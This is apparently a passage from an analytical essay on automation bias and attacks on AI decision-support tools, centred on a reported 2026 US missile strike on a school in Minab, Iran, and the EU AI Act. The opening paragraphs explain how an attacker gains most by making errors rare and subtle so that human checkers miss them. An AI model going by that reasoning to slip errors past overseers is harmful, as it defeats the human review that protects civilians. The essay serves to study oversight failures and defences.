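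An attacker can gain far more by making errors hard to notice than by making them frequent. Suppose a doctor abandons a dosing tool after noticing three wrong doses. If the doctor notices half of all wrong doses, an average of three go unnoticed before the tool is abandoned. If the errors are subtle and the doctor notices only one in ten, the average is 27. Attacking every patient instead of every tenth patient would make the doctor abandon the tool sooner, without changing these averages.

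People are also less careful with a tool that has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Fan and colleagues similarly expect users to check less after a run of correct answers, so they may miss a serious error that follows. A rare, well-timed attack on a reliable tool could therefore be more dangerous than a constant attack on an unreliable one.

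The protection that comes from lost trust also depends on people seeing errors in time. A doctor may notice an absurd dose before giving it, but the effect of a slightly wrong one can look like the illness itself. In a military operation, people may not notice a mistake until it has done damage. Fan and colleagues add that people under tight deadlines tend to follow the machine and skip checks, even when the stakes are high, as in emergency triage.

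### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh, an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 120 children. The most detailed public account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that relies mainly on unnamed officials, some involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

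The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite pictures show that walls separated it from the base by 2017, and that it had painted walls and a football pitch by 2018. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

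Staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, entered the site into the Maven Smart System along with other possible targets. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines more than 150 data sources and helps staff choose and plan strikes. The school became a recommended target for the first day. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven also used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications. The reporting does not establish what part, if any, Claude played in this strike.

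The officials described several failures that left the error uncorrected. The government wanted an overwhelming attack, and American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Maven cut the time staff spent on target lists from hours to several minutes. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, leaving Central Command with one such specialist instead of ten. No one from these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

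The officials said some staff also relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. This resembles the error of omission that the West Point experiment could not measure. People who believe a system warns them about old data may take the absence of a warning as confirmation that the data is current.

A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told reporters that the function had already found some.

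Early accounts placed the blame differently. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quoted former military officials as saying that people had supplied Maven with stale data. This is compatible with the later accounts, because relying too much on a machine is also a human error. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not show that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, has said that people kept final authority over what to strike.

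NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite pictures that did not show the school. But pictures that old would date from 2019, and should have shown the walls and playground that were visible in 2018. The staff may have used older pictures than reported, or looked at pictures of the school without recognising it. The second explanation would suggest a failure of attention as well as of data.

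The Pentagon's findings could resolve this, but it has not published them. Its inquiry began in March, and in July CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had not ordered the intelligence review that is normally part of such an inquiry. By September, officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold the findings until at least after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the war for Newsweek in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

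The strike shows that one false record can pass every stage of review without an enemy's help, so an attacker who planted such a record might not need to fool a model. It is not evidence that inversion can misdirect an army, because none of these accounts alleges that anyone inverted Maven's models or attacked the system in any other way.

### Which checks would catch the error?

A second source helps most if its evidence is independent. Suppose a second source in the two districts confirms 90% of the real targets and 10% of the false alerts. If its errors are unrelated to the detector's, confirmed alerts are right 77% of the time in district A, up from 27% for all alerts, and 52% of the time in district B, up from 11%. The army also misses about one more real target in each district. If the second source only repeats the database that caused the detector's errors, it confirms every alert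 and the shares stay at 27% and 11%.

Independent evidence that the Minab site was a school was easy to find. Military Times cites a Reuters investigation that found the school had its own website and was active on social media. United Nations investigators concluded that the US had not done everything feasible to verify that the site was a military target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. It would probably have made little difference if several more officers had reviewed the same database entry.

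Checks also take time. At 1,000 targets a day, one ten-minute check of each would take 167 hours of work a day, or about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. That is few for a large military, but more than the Pentagon's remaining civilian-harm teams, which had fewer than 20 people in total. Extra time helps little, though, if reviewers spend it looking at the same outdated images.

Recorded reasons can help analysts compare a tool's recommendation with their own judgement. Participants in the West Point experiment could make this comparison because they had to answer before they saw the advice. Analysts could likewise write down what they see at a site before the tool shows its recommendation. The experiment did not test how much answering first helps, because nobody received the advice first. But Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the best protection against automation bias comes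 from designs that make users think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

A written record also lets the next person see what a decision was based on. For a target, it could give the date of the latest picture and the name of whoever last confirmed the site's use. The analyst in 2019 wrote down what had changed in Minab, but the note stayed in a separate system. A record works as a safeguard only if the decision can't go ahead until someone has dealt with any warning in the record.

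Palantir's new function automates part of this work and can compare dates across thousands of targets. However, it may strengthen the belief that Maven will flag any problem. Its value depends on how many outdated entries it misses, and nobody has published that figure.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or form part of certain medical devices. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

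Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures against poisoned training data, adversarial examples and "confidentiality attacks", a term broad enough to cover model inversion. The article sets no limit on how much a model may leak or how often an attack may succeed.

Neither article applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU adopted a delay in June. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. The National Law Review lists credit assessment in the first group and medical devices in the second, so a bank's lending model has to comply eight months before a dosing tool that counts as a medical device.

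The Act does not cover systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could buy a targeting tool that meets neither article, though a supplier who also sells the tool for civilian use has to comply for that use. The law of war still governs how the army conducts attacks, but it sets no technical standard for software.

### Restriction or continued use?

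Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a statement from 12 March, argues that the use of outdated intelligence in Minab shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, and calls for reform and accountability in the US military. The argument is about precautions rather than software, but it has consequences for targeting tools. If a tool proposes targets faster than people can verify them, an army that follows every proposal cannot meet its duty to verify, however accurate the tool is. To meet that duty, the army would have to slow down, add reviewers or stop using the tool for targets near civilians.

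Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that the officers reviewing targets have so little time that mistakes are inevitable. He also doubts that the speed is worth the risk, because leaders have confused striking more targets with winning. The US had hit 13,000 targets by the end of the first month. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November.

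Bruun and Bo propose a narrower limit for autonomous weapons, whose users may be unable to check an output once the weapon is active. They would allow these weapons only where the risk of harmful bias is low, such as in attacks on clearly identifiable military objects in areas without civilians. An army could apply the same test to decision-support systems when it has no time to review their output. The attack on the school in Minab would have failed this test if anyone had known the school was there, so the test still depends on current information about where civilians are.

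Supporters of continued use can compare the tools with the staff they replace. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that an American unit with 20 people using Maven performed about as well at targeting as a cell with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In principle, the people this frees could check the results. Staff without such a system also make fatal mistakes, and the crew of the *Vincennes* made theirs by ignoring what their system showed. Cadets seldom followed wrong advice in a short aircraft quiz, which suggests that automation bias is not inevitable, although the quiz is weak evidence about war.

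Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, object to treating all these tools alike. Programs that merge satellite pictures, recommend targets or plan supply routes fail in different ways, so an argument against one may not apply to the others. On this view, the failures in Minab would justify strict conditions on tools that recommend targets from stored intelligence, but not a ban on software that schedules fuel deliveries.

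The two sides also count errors differently. Suppose a tool halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong site but lets an army carry out five times as many strikes. Each strike is less likely to hit the wrong site, but the army hits the wrong site two and a half times as often overall. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Without such checks, he said, an army cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. He added that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.
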